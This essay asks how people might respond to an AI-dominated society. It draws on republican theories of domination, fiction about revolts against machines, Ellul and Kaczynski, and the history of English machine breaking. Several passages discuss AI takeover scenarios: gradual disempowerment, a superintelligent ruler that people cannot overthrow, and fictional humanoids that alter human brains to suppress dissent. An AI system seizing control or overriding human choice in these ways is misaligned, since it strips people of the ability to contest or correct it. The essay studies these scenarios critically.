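# Revolt, adaptation or quiet resistance: how people might respond to a society dominated by AI

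## What would it mean for AI to dominate a society, and how can people respond?

In an AI-dominated society, AI systems, or a few people acting through them, make the decisions that govern most people's lives, and those affected cannot effectively contest the decisions. No country fits that description at the end of 2026, though software already assigns shifts, scores loan applications and picks much of what people see online. People could revolt or get used to it, the two responses usually discussed, but they could also strike, sue or deliberately work slowly. Because nobody has lived in such a society, the evidence on what people would do is indirect, and comes from earlier periods when machines changed work, research on why people obey or rebel, and the opposition that AI has already met.

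### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit developed a leading account of domination. He writes in the republican tradition, which runs from ancient Rome through Machiavelli to the English and American revolutions and equates freedom with having no master. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes the definition in Pettit's 1997 book, which says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Under this definition, a party that has this power dominates others even if it never uses it.

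Pettit's standard example, which he described to the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, is a Roman slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. On the view of liberty that most people now hold, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous, you are free as long as nobody interferes with you, so this slave is largely free. The Romans thought he was not free at all, and Pettit agrees with them in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, because whatever the slave does, he does because the master lets him. Berlin compared freedom to open doors, and Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one. His modern parallel is an employer whom the law allows to fire people at will, since even an indulgent employer's staff depend on that indulgence lasting.

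On one common reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* sets out, power is "arbitrary" when the people subject to it do not control it. Such power need not be random. A slave who learns to read his master's moods suffers fewer beatings but is no freer. In Pettit's example, a woman gives a friend the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return them without a day's notice, however much she begs. He can thwart her, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. The amount of work a society hands to machines therefore does very little to determine whether its people are dominated. A city could let software run all its traffic lights, under a council that voters can dismiss, without anyone being dominated.

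Critics going back to William Paley in 1785 have objected that this is a roundabout way of asking for security. If the master is certain to stay kind, they ask, what is the slave missing? Pettit answers that some ways of making interference unlikely are better than others. Improving the master's character can do it, but only reducing his power gives the slave any freedom. I think most people would accept this about slavery.

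 Whether people who live well under a master actually mind having one is an empirical matter, and the philosophy does not settle it.

Pettit and Berlin agree that being free can't only mean getting what you want, because a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, which both find absurd. So people can adapt to an arrangement, even happily, while it continues to dominate them.

### Who would hold the power

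"AI rules" could describe at least three situations, and they give people very different things to push against.

In the most familiar form of AI domination, people rule through AI. A company manages its workforce with software, or a government uses it to police and pay its citizens, and the owners and ministers stay in charge. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, argues that social media and advertising algorithms already give technology companies this sort of power, since users have little means of holding anyone to account for how the algorithms steer them. Hamilton also reports a contrary argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram: an algorithm has no will, so it cannot be anyone's master, and it removes the moods and prejudices of the official it replaces. But they say a bank's lending algorithm reduces domination only if customers can challenge its decisions and it does not simply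 pass on its makers' will. Otherwise, the master is whoever controls the software, and people can identify and act against them. Workers can strike against a company, and voters can remove a minister. Pettit's remedies for overbearing employers, laws against dismissal without cause and strong unions, also assume an opponent people can identify.

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. Firms, courts and ministries could keep handing decisions to AI because it makes them faster or more cheaply, until human wishes hardly affect what those institutions do. Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A clerk in such a system could truthfully tell a complainant that neither she nor her boss has the authority to help. In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) described bureaucracy similarly, as "rule by Nobody" and "a tyranny without a tyrant".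 She thought it made violence more attractive because it left people with nobody to argue with or put pressure on. But she was generalising from the student rebellions of the 1960s, and people with nobody to blame might just as easily become resigned. This process is also hard to classify as domination for Pettit, who holds that impersonal arrangements dominate people only by exposing them to domination by other agents. Some other republicans think the arrangements themselves can dominate. Whichever view is right, the people affected still cannot find anyone with the authority to help them.

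Finally, AI systems might themselves rule. Sparrow applies the example of the kindly master to this case. Suppose engineers build a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, that cares about our welfare. Sparrow argues that we would still live as we liked only because it let us, like a pet with the run of the house, and that we would have every reason to flatter it. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom, in the last resort, because they could overthrow it, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt. Sparrow admits that an AI guaranteed never to want to act against us strains republican intuitions, but replies that it still could if it wanted to.

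*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) adds a reason why the usual republican remedy for an overly powerful institution might not work. That remedy is to reform the institution by narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. An independent central bank, for example, is tolerable partly because legislators can rewrite its instructions. But if the power comes from the sheer gap in ability between ruler and ruled, reform "loses its target". This argument concerns a radical gap, so it does not apply to every capable system a ministry might buy.

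The people affected may find it hard to tell these situations apart. A letter refusing a benefit claim reads the same whether a minister ordered the cut, no official can alter the AI system, or the system itself sets policy. People who want to resist would first have to work out which situation they were in.

### The range of responses

In a hypothetical town, one warehouse company employs most of the people who have jobs. Software hires the packers, sets their pace, rates them and dismisses them. At the benefits office, another system decides every claim, and clerks read out its decisions. The table gives one example of each way people might respond, and shows how openly they do it and whether they do it together or alone.

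| Response | Open or hidden | Collective or individual | An act in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution: a mass attempt, violent or not, to overthrow those who rule and change how rule works | Open | Collective | Residents join a national general strike meant to bring down the government and end automated rule |
| Riot and machine breaking | Open, though participants may hide their identity | Usually collective | After a round of dismissals, a crowd wrecks the scanners at the warehouse gate |
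| Open protest and bargaining | Open | Mostly collective | Packers strike until the company agrees that a person will review each dismissal |
| Everyday resistance: small acts that deny a power what it wants without confronting it | Hidden | Mostly individual, with others keeping quiet about it | A packer works just fast enough to avoid a warning, and never faster |
| Exit | Either | Usually individual | A family moves to a town with other employers |
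| Adaptation: adjusting to the arrangement without trying to change it | Neither; there is nothing to hide | Usually individual | A packer retrains to service the warehouse robots |

The political scientist James Scott made everyday resistance a subject of study in its own right. It is the hardest response to observe, because it works by going unnoticed, and it is not always clearly distinct from adaptation. A claimant who learns which phrases the benefits system favours and uses them on his forms may be adjusting to the rules or cheating them, and the forms would look the same either way.

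People already oppose AI at these different scales. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists hunger strikes by individuals, attempts to sabotage models with corrupted data, and strikes in the creative industries for rules on AI use. Jedlička also expects people whose living depends on AI to organise in its defence, as "AI-loyalists" against "anti-AI radicals". In the town, the robot technicians might well oppose the packers' strike. People will not all respond the same way, so resisters may face opposition from their neighbours before they confront the company.

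### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a simpler way of sorting responses in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Voice ranges from a letter of complaint to an uprising. Loyalty, for Hirschman, was an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. Later writers often use the word to mean staying and putting up with things, which is closer to adaptation.

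Exit and voice can weaken each other. The people who leave first are often those who care most and would have complained loudest. If the packers' best organiser finds a job elsewhere, the strike may lose its leader, while the company loses only one worker.

The possibility of leaving can also make a complaint effective. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) reworks Hirschman's idea into a general model, and a simple game shows the logic. Suppose a state has taken from a citizen something worth 1 to each of them. Leaving is worth E to her, while staying and accepting the loss is worth 0. Her staying is worth L to the state. She complains, which lowers her payoff by c, and the state must decide whether to give back what it took.

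If E is below 0, she will stay even if the state ignores her. The state then keeps both the thing and the citizen, for a total of 1 + L, so it has no reason to respond. If E is above 0, she will leave if ignored. The state gets 1 if she leaves and L if it gives way and she stays, so it gives way only when L is greater than 1. Complaining therefore works only when the state needs her and she has somewhere to go, and it is worth her trouble when 1 − c exceeds E.

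Both conditions look fragile in the town. If robots take over the packing, L falls. If every benefits office in the country runs the same system, a claimant can escape it only by emigrating, so E falls too. But the game has a single citizen, whose only threat is to leave. Several hundred packers who cannot leave can still stop the warehouse as long as it depends on their work, and being stuck there together may lead them to organise.

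### One person, several responses

Suppose one of the packers, Ruth, keeps her pace just above the level that triggers a warning and has told nobody. Two evenings a week she takes the course in robot maintenance. She pays her union dues and votes for the strike, and she has also applied for a job at a hospital in the next city. On the night the crowd wrecks the scanners, she stands at the back without throwing anything.

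In the same month, Ruth is resisting quietly, bargaining openly, adapting and preparing to leave, so her response can't be classified as either revolt or adaptation. Her choices make sense together. The course is insurance in case the strike fails, and an offer from the hospital would raise her E and make her bolder on the picket line. But the choices also conflict, because once she is qualified to repair the robots, she has a stake in the company keeping them.

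What Ruth can achieve depends on who holds the power. If the warehouse manager can change the software, the strike can put pressure on the manager to do so. If the manager can't, because insurers and customers require the system and no one person can withdraw it, she may get a sympathetic meeting but no change to the rules. If nobody controls the system, working slowly and leaving may be the only options on her list that don't need its approval, and even those depend on what it detects and where else it is in charge. An official who saw only her attendance record and course certificate would conclude that she had adapted.

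## Where did the expectation of a revolt against machines come from?

In June 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by a young English sheep farmer named Samuel Butler. In the letter, now in his *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life that people are breeding far faster than nature bred the animals. He expects machines to eventually rule people kindly, as people rule horses and dogs, because machines will still need someone to feed and repair them. Then he calls for "war to the death" against every machine. He writes that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that people are already willing slaves.

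The letter is partly a joke, but it contains two predictions that later writers developed separately. One is that people will revolt because they can see what the machines are turning into. The other is that they will submit because life with machines is comfortable and they can't manage without them. The letter also raises a problem of timing. While machines are weak, people could destroy them but have little reason to, and by the time they have a reason, they may no longer be able to.

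Butler's letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a country without modern machinery. Five hundred years earlier, a scholar there had written a treatise against machines. He feared the speed at which machines were improving, not any machine that already existed. He admitted that rebelling would cause terrible suffering, but thought that delay would make it worse, because each improvement left more people depending on machines to stay alive. He granted that most people would accept any arrangement that fed and clothed them more cheaply, and that the change would be too gradual to shock them, but answered only that the prospect horrified him.

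The Erewhonians took his side. A civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" is said to have halved the population, and the anti-machinists won with the most advanced weapons they could invent. They destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years, a limit they settled on after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle used by washerwomen. Nobody revolts over wages or hunger. Butler's novel, one of the earliest about a revolt against machines, presents the war as the folly of a gullible people who will follow any clever argument to its conclusion.

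### War over thinking machines

Frank Herbert took Butler's name for the "Butlerian Jihad", a war in the distant past of his novel *Dune* (1965). The glossary entry that Sci Phi Journal quotes describes a 93-year crusade against computers and conscious robots, which left behind the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert explains the cause only briefly, through a character who recalls that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, and that other people who had machines then enslaved them. The rebels were fighting human masters at least in part. People still have masters after the revolt, as an emperor and noble families rule in the novel and specially trained humans do the computers' calculations for them.

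Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who built artificial brains, forecast a similar war. He wrote an early version of the forecast in 1989, which appeared as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), and expanded it into a book in 2005. "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect vastly more capable than a human one. As de Garis summarizes it in *The Artilect War*, household robots get cleverer every year until people start asking whether to set a limit. Political parties form around the answer. "Cosmists" want to build artilects, almost as a religion, while "Terrans" want to stop them because artilects might exterminate humanity. A third party, the "Cyborgs", hope to turn themselves into artilects by adding to their brains.

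The Terrans reason that they must strike before artilects exist, because afterwards they would certainly lose. The Cosmists anticipate this and arm themselves. De Garis expects assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories, then a Terran coup and a war that kills billions. He told Vice, in *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, that he rejected the usual film plot of humans against machines, because people would become alarmed before the machines became very intelligent. He therefore predicts a war to prevent an AI-dominated society, and thinks a revolt inside one would come too late.

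Two sides can end up in a war that neither wants if each believes that waiting favours the other. But de Garis gets his death toll by extrapolating from the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, which is very little data. He also reports that when he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they split between 60/40 and 40/60. He thinks such an even split will make the conflict more bitter. But he says most of these people were, like him, deeply ambivalent, and people who can see both sides are usually reluctant to fight.

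### Comfortable submission

E. M. Forster described the opposite outcome in *The Machine Stops* (1909), which he later called a reaction to the optimistic futures of H. G. Wells. Almost everyone lives alone in an underground room, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. When a gasping noise spoils the music, Vashti, a lecturer, complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. It promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee, which doesn't accept complaints from individuals. She eventually hears the gasps as part of the melody, and her neighbours get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater.

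Then the beds stop arriving, and people can't get used to going without sleep. They become angry, but they assume that someone is sabotaging the Machine, and they want to avenge it. The Committee admits that the repair equipment needs repair, and its honesty wins everyone's sympathy. By now nobody understands the whole Machine. When it fails, the people who depend on it die in the tunnels, some of them still praying to it.

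In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the world is governed by ten human Controllers, who make sure people like the lives they get. The state grows embryos in bottles, prepares each one for a caste, repeats slogans to sleeping children and hands out a pleasant drug called soma. John, who grew up outside this society, tries to start a revolt by throwing a hospital's soma ration out of a window and telling the workers he has come to free them. They attack him, and the police calm everyone with soma vapour and a recorded speech about being happy and good.

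In both stories, people fought at first. Forster mentions a "Great Rebellion", whose dead the authorities left lying around the exits as a warning. Huxley's Controllers machine-gunned and gassed dissenters before they decided that conditioning worked better than force. People became content after they were defeated, so their contentment doesn't show that they would have accepted the system if they had been free to refuse it at the start.

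In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, more of the pressure comes through ordinary business. Underhill sells clumsy household androids. A rival firm arrives with perfect ones, called humanoids, whose only rule is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The humanoids offer every home a free trial and ask the owners to sign over their property in exchange for permanent service. Within a day, one of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid says he needn't work, a customer wants her money back, and the bank calls in Underhill's loan. A humanoid politely tells Underhill that he has no choice, and he realizes that hitting it would be pointless.

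Each customer's decision to accept the free trial is reasonable, but together their decisions leave Underhill with no business to defend. The humanoids later take control of anything that could hurt anyone, including most of what people enjoy. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts that they operate on the brains of those who object, removing the urge to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. Underhill fears the operation, so at the end he assures them that he is perfectly happy, and a survey of his town would find no discontent.

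### Breaking the machines and mending them

Kurt Vonnegut worked in public relations at General Electric, where he saw machines taking over skilled factory work. In his novel *Player Piano* (1952), people revolt against the machines and later return to them. The novel is set in an automated America run by a small class of engineers and managers. Most other people have food and housing but no work that anyone needs, apart from jobs in the army and a public works corps.

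A few dissident engineers and intellectuals organise a rising in several cities. In Ilium, New York, they plan to take the police station, the courthouse and the factory complex with little damage, then put people back in place of the automatic controls. The crowd doesn't stick to the plan. One man proudly reports that he has blown up the sewage plant. Others set off to smash the automatic bakery, and when Paul Proteus, one of the leaders, says the town will need it, they answer that it is a machine. Most of the other cities fail to rise. The government announces by helicopter that Ilium has six hours to hand over its leaders or face a six-month blockade.

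The rebel leaders hope to use the blockade to prove that a town can live without machines. Instead, according to LitCharts' *Player Piano*, they find a crowd watching a man repair a machine that sells an orange drink hardly anyone likes, while others fetch him spare parts. The repairers are doing skilled work in front of people who admire it, which the automated economy had denied them, even if the scene also looks like submission. Paul and his friend Finnerty, sitting in the wrecked factory, admit that they were happiest when they were designing it. Moore (2019), in *The Price of Mechanization*, reads the novel as an attack on the social structures hidden behind the use of machines, more than on the machines themselves. On that reading, the rebels destroyed the wrong things, because they resented the ranking of people that decided who was useful.

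### Ellul: technique absorbs revolt

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that revolts of this kind were bound to fail.

1. "Technique" covers any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient one available. It includes advertising and office procedure as well as machines.
2. Once a more efficient method exists, anyone who refuses it loses to those who use it. A firm loses its customers and an army loses its battles, so the choice is hardly a choice.
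3. Techniques cause problems that need further techniques. Cars fill the streets, and the city then needs traffic engineers.
4. People who oppose the system need efficient methods too. They have to raise money and run campaigns, and if they win they must keep the power stations going.
5. Discontent that never becomes organised finds an outlet in entertainment, including rebellious books and music, after which people go back to work.

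Ellul concluded that revolts may change who is in charge but leave technique at least as strong as before. But in a foreword to the American edition, he allowed that a general war, divine intervention or enough people becoming aware of the danger could change the course of events.

Ellul's step about efficiency is the weakest. A method is efficient only for some purpose, and people can change the purpose. Engineers can time a city's traffic lights efficiently either to move cars quickly or to let old people cross the road safely. Ellul's theory is also very hard to test. If a revolt fails, he can say technique was too strong, and if it wins and then builds hospitals, he can say technique has absorbed it. His point that opponents need efficient methods holds up better against these objections, since even Butler's anti-machinists relied on new weapons.

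### Kaczynski: the system must be overthrown

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who had read Ellul, drew a more violent conclusion. He killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and used the threat of more to get his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future* into the *Washington Post*. Jordyn Abrams, in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), calls him the ideological forefather of today's anti-technology extremists. The argument of his essay can be separated from his crimes:

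1. People need goals that take real effort, and they need to reach them largely by their own decisions.
2. Industrial society provides necessities in return for little more than obedience, while large organisations make the decisions that matter. People are badly suited to living this way.
3. Better leaders wouldn't help, because so complex a system can work only by regulating behaviour closely.
4. Nobody can keep the good parts and discard the bad, because the parts depend on one another. Modern medicine needs the chemical industry and computers.
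5. Reforms don't last. Each new technology looks attractive by itself, then stops being optional. Once towns had spread out to suit the car, many people had to drive.
6. Only the overthrow of the whole system would therefore restore freedom, and sooner is better, because a larger system would do more damage when it collapsed.

Kaczynski thought people might drift into relying on AI's decisions until switching the machines off would amount to suicide, which is similar to the reasoning in Butler's treatise.

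Kaczynski's psychological premises are shaky. People in rich industrial countries generally report more satisfaction with their lives than people in poor ones, and before industrialisation roughly half of all children died before adulthood. His conclusion also doesn't follow. Even if every reform failed, a revolution could fail too. It would have to succeed almost everywhere at once, or the countries that kept their industry would dominate the rest. Since industry now feeds most of the world, a successful revolution would cause mass death, which Kaczynski accepted.

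### Technologies that people refused

The best evidence against both arguments is that societies have turned down particular technologies. In 1978 Austrians voted, by 50.5% to 49.5%, against switching on a nuclear power station already built at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the agreement has held for nearly forty years. Many countries forbid the cloning of human beings. The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, says that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička adds that the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI in quite different ways, which would be odd if the technology determined how it was used.

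These cases refute the claim that people can never refuse an efficient technology or make a reform last, but they don't show that a society can give up something that most of its other activities depend on. Manufacturers found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and Austria went on using electricity, some of it imported from neighbours with reactors. Bans can also be broken in secret, as when the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then built an enormous programme to make them.

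Austrians stopped their reactor through a referendum that the government obeyed, but people in an AI-dominated society would, by definition, have no such effective vote. Past bans are therefore good evidence that people can prevent that kind of society or shape how it arrives, but much weaker evidence that they could undo it.

### From stories to evidence

Novelists choose how their revolts end, so we can't judge how likely people are to rebel or submit by counting the novels in which they do. Novelists also need a plot, which may be why these books have so many wars and collapses and hardly any negotiated agreements. Polemicists such as Kaczynski, who was trying to justify a campaign of murder, choose their examples too.

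Forecasts can also change what happens. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they believe it is failing. If enough people believed de Garis, they might arm themselves and bring on the war he predicted, or agree on limits early and prevent it.

The stories are more useful for the specific claims they make, which researchers can check against evidence. Vonnegut's crowd wrecks the bakery along with the factory, and historians can find out whether real machine breakers were so indiscriminate. Forster's characters get used to faults that nobody fixes and stop complaining, while Underhill, out of fear, says he is happy. Researchers can look for both kinds of behaviour in workplaces and under dictatorships, although the two would look the same to an observer.

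## When did workers attack machines, and what did they gain?

The English workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1832 were usually more selective than Vonnegut's rioters, who smash a bakery because it is a machine. The workers attacked particular machines belonging to particular employers, mostly in years when trade was bad, and often after Parliament had ignored their petitions. Some won higher wages for a while, and some kept a machine out of their district for years, but the authorities hanged dozens of them.

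### The Luddites

Machine breaking was already an old custom. In 1675 silk weavers in Spitalfields, in east London, spent four days breaking and burning looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty. A century later, a bill to regulate wages and apprenticeships in the stocking trade failed in Parliament. Nottingham knitters then destroyed about 300 knitting frames belonging to Samuel Need, an employer who had given evidence against them.

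Before 1811, textile workers spent years asking Parliament to keep the old laws that protected their trades, as Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. In 1809 Parliament repealed the rule that woollen workers must have served an apprenticeship. Weavers sent petitions, one with a reported 130,000 signatures, but gained nothing useful. When they held mass meetings in Manchester, soldiers shot two of them dead. Parliament had also banned unions and collective bargaining in 1799, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. Then trade slumped in late 1810, employers cut wages, and food prices rose sharply.

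The first protest came in February 1811, when knitters in Arnold, a village outside Nottingham, broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires, small parts that the knitting frames needed to run. They left the wires in churches and offered to return them if employers paid fair prices in cash, hired only trained workers and stopped making "cut-ups", a cheap type of stocking. The employers refused, and on the night of 11 March a crowd broke about 60 frames. Two weeks later, a public meeting condemned the attacks but agreed to restore the old rates of pay. By late April the attacks had stopped.

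The attacks began again in the autumn, when trade was worse and employers were bringing in wide frames that women could operate for lower wages. On 10 November attackers fought their way into the house of Hollingworth, a stocking manufacturer, and one of them was shot dead. They destroyed the furniture and every wide frame but left the standard frames alone.

The attackers called themselves followers of Ned Ludd, who was said to have smashed stocking frames in Leicestershire in 1779. Employers received letters in his name. *Riotous Assemblies* (Randall, 2006) reprints one, signed by the "General of the Army of Redressers", which warned an employer that "if you give us the Trouble of coming so far", the attackers would burn down his buildings as well.

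In Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with hand shears weighing 40 or 50 pounds. Shearing frames did the same job with far less labour. From February 1812 men with blackened faces broke the frames in small workshops, and by early April they or the frightened owners had put most of these frames around Leeds and Huddersfield out of use. The croppers then turned to the big mills. About 300 of them wrecked one near Wakefield, but three nights later armed defenders at William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds drove the attackers off, and two Luddites died. A few croppers then murdered the mill owner William Horsfall, and others raided houses for guns.

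In Lancashire and Cheshire, workers mainly attacked steam-powered looms, and the attacks overlapped with food riots. The crowd that broke the looms at a factory in Edgley, near Stockport, included coal miners and carters, who did not weave for a living. They had rioted over food the day before.

The government treated all this as one rebellion. According to *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952), it sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808 to fight Napoleon's armies. Early in 1812 Parliament raised the maximum penalty for breaking a frame from fourteen years' exile in a penal colony to death. The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813, three of them for Horsfall's murder. Scattered attacks continued until 1816, when raiders smashed the lace machines in John Heathcoat's factory at Loughborough.

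### Bargaining or revolution?

Historians disagree about what the Luddites were trying to do. Eric Hobsbawm called much machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". He distinguished workers who attacked a machine because it took their work from those who attacked an employer's property to make him pay more, and he put the Nottinghamshire Luddites in the second group. Knitting frames had been in use for two centuries, so they were not a new threat.

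Hobsbawm's best evidence is a letter that Nottingham's town clerk wrote in 1814. Knitters were on strike against a firm whose workers mostly owned their own machines, so the firm suffered as soon as they stopped work. But most firms rented frames out, which gave them control over the knitters. The clerk thought the most effective way to coerce those firms was to destroy their frames. Breaking the frames also guaranteed that nobody worked, in a trade scattered across hundreds of cottages, where knitters had no strike fund and plenty of hungry people were willing to take a striker's place.

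Workers often spared machines that didn't threaten them. Printers mostly accepted power presses after 1815, and coal miners, who rioted readily over other things, didn't object much to blasting with explosives, because the coal cutters kept their position. In 1778–80 Lancashire crowds destroyed large spinning machines, which were suitable only for factories, but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer, which people could use at home. These workers objected to a change in who controlled their work.

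E. P. Thompson thought Luddism also had a revolutionary strand. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), he named his chapter on the Luddites "An Army of Redressers", after their own name for themselves. He argued that the government had stripped working people of their old protections at a time when they could neither vote nor legally organise, so some of them went underground. They swore secret oaths, drilled on the moors at night and stole guns, which they did not need for breaking shearing frames. Thompson thought the movement came close to insurrection. Earlier historians had dismissed the reports of plots because spies wrote them, but he replied that the plotters were unlikely to have kept records of their own when they could be hanged for plotting.

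Malcolm Thomis was more sceptical in *The Luddites* (1970). He thought machines were simply an easy target in disputes about work, and doubted that the people who broke them had political aims. Spies had a reason to invent conspiracies, because they were paid for reporting unrest. Other sceptics add that the Luddites had no central committee, and that soldiers' brutality explains much of their growing violence.

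The lack of documents is weak evidence for either side, because a well-kept secret would leave as few records as a plot that never existed. There are hints of contact between regions. A spy seized a letter to "General Ludd, junior" at Huddersfield from "Peter Plush", who called himself secretary to General Ludd senior at Nottingham. The letter could have been a real message, a joke or a forgery by the spy.

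Hobsbawm's account fits Nottinghamshire best, where the breakers took hostages, made demands and paused when employers raised pay. But Griffin cites research showing that neither unions nor appeals to the law played much part in the villages there, so the bargaining was less like trade unionism than events in the town suggest. Thompson's account fits Yorkshire better after the defeat at Rawfolds, when a mill owner was murdered, because killing an employer could not get him to raise wages. Still, the men who stole the guns never used them in a rising. Jeremiah Brandreth, an unemployed knitter and probably a former Luddite, did lead a small rising in Derbyshire in 1817, but a government spy had encouraged it, and soldiers quickly dispersed the marchers.

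### Captain Swing

English farm labourers threshed grain in winter, beating it out of its husks with a flail, a stick hinged to a longer handle. Threshing could provide up to half of their earnings between autumn and spring. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models often broke down, but after 1810 they became cheaper and more reliable. With a horse-powered machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much grain, and farmers could employ women and boys to run it.

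Labourers in eastern England broke threshing machines in 1816 and again in 1822. The largest wave began in August 1830 in the Elham Valley in Kent, where a group of labourers, craftsmen and small farmers warned farmers to stop using their machines. Some farmers complied. On 24 August about two dozen men broke a machine belonging to a farmer who had not, and over the next month a growing gang did the same across a wider area.

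The magistrates could have sentenced the first men they convicted to seven years' transportation, but they feared reprisals and gave them four days in jail. Griffin argues that labourers elsewhere took the sentence as proof that the Elham men were in the right, and that this turned a local dispute into a movement. The Peel Web, a history website, reports that gangs had smashed about a hundred machines in east Kent by the end of October. Farmers began to receive letters signed "Swing". Wages in the riot counties averaged 8 shillings and 4 pence a week, and as the riots spread, crowds also demanded higher pay, lower rents and lower tithes, the tax that supported the clergy. Arsonists burned barns and corn stacks at night.

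The army eventually put the riots down. Courts passed 252 death sentences. The government reduced most of them, but it hanged nineteen people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

### Did the machines cause the riots?

A poor harvest, cold wet weather and news of revolutions in France and Belgium all came in 1830, so the machines might have been only a minor grievance. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested this by comparing 9,674 parishes, the small church districts of England and Wales. Using earlier researchers' work on court records and newspapers, they counted more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on officials across 45 counties from 1830 to 1832.

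Nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one, such as farm sales that included a machine and manufacturers' lists of customers. They added machines described in official surveys of farming. The chance of at least one riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in parishes without one.

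Parishes with machines could differ from their neighbours in other ways. Farmers who expected trouble may also have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. To get around these problems, Caprettini and Voth used clay soil as what economists call an instrument, something that made machines more or less likely but had no other connection to riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy, wet clay soils. The clay was also there long before the machines. If parishes on clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, and if clay affected riots only through machines, then the difference in riots must come from the machines.

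After adjusting for population and other differences, a parish entirely on clay had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than one with no clay, and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 6.4 riots for each extra machine. Clay parishes had been about as restless as the others before 1830, and they had similar levels of poor relief and a similar mix of occupations. Still, nobody can prove that clay affected riots only through machines. A bad wheat harvest, for example, would have hurt wheat-growing parishes with or without machines.

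The plain comparison, without the clay, gives only 0.39 extra riots for each machine. This estimate is so much lower partly because the sources missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever had an advertisement for one. Many parishes with machines are therefore counted as having none, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were and lowers the plain estimate.

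The same gap in the records pushes the clay estimate up. If advertisements and surveys recorded one machine in nine everywhere, 6.4 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine. Farmers' caution about buying machines in restless places also distorts the plain estimate, a problem the clay method avoids. The clay estimate mainly reflects wheat-growing parishes, where a machine took away the most winter work.

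Even so, 6.4 is probably too high. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, and multiplying the two figures gives 0.39 riots per parish caused by machines, more than the 0.31 that took place from all causes. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 10, and a figure near the bottom of that range is easier to believe. It would still mean that machines caused a large share of the riots.

### Where people rioted, and where they didn't

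There was no riot in 86% of parishes. Threshing machines roughly doubled the risk, but about 74% of parishes with a recorded machine still had no riot, even though one barn fire was enough to count as one. Many districts had used the machines for decades before 1830 without any organised opposition.

Most of the riots happened in parishes where the records show no machine. Just over 500 parishes had a recorded machine, and about 135 of those had riots. Another 1,250 or so parishes had riots but no recorded machine. Some of the 1,250 certainly had machines that the newspapers missed. In others, labourers rioted over wages, tithes or the way the parish treated its poor.

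Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest a manufacturing centre (within about 74 kilometres) as in the other half. Drawing on Hirschman's exit and voice, they argue that labourers who could leave for a factory town had less need to riot. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, where labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Families that had lost their animals had little to fall back on when they lost their threshing work. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive, because the clay method doesn't work well on half the parishes at a time.

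In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire. Someone will always throw a match, he says, so the question is why the forest was dry. But the trigger mattered too, as parishes closer to Elham had more riots, which suggests that people copied their neighbours. Aidt and Leon (2018), in *Structural factors or contagion?*, also found that the type of farming and people's capacity to organise played a part.

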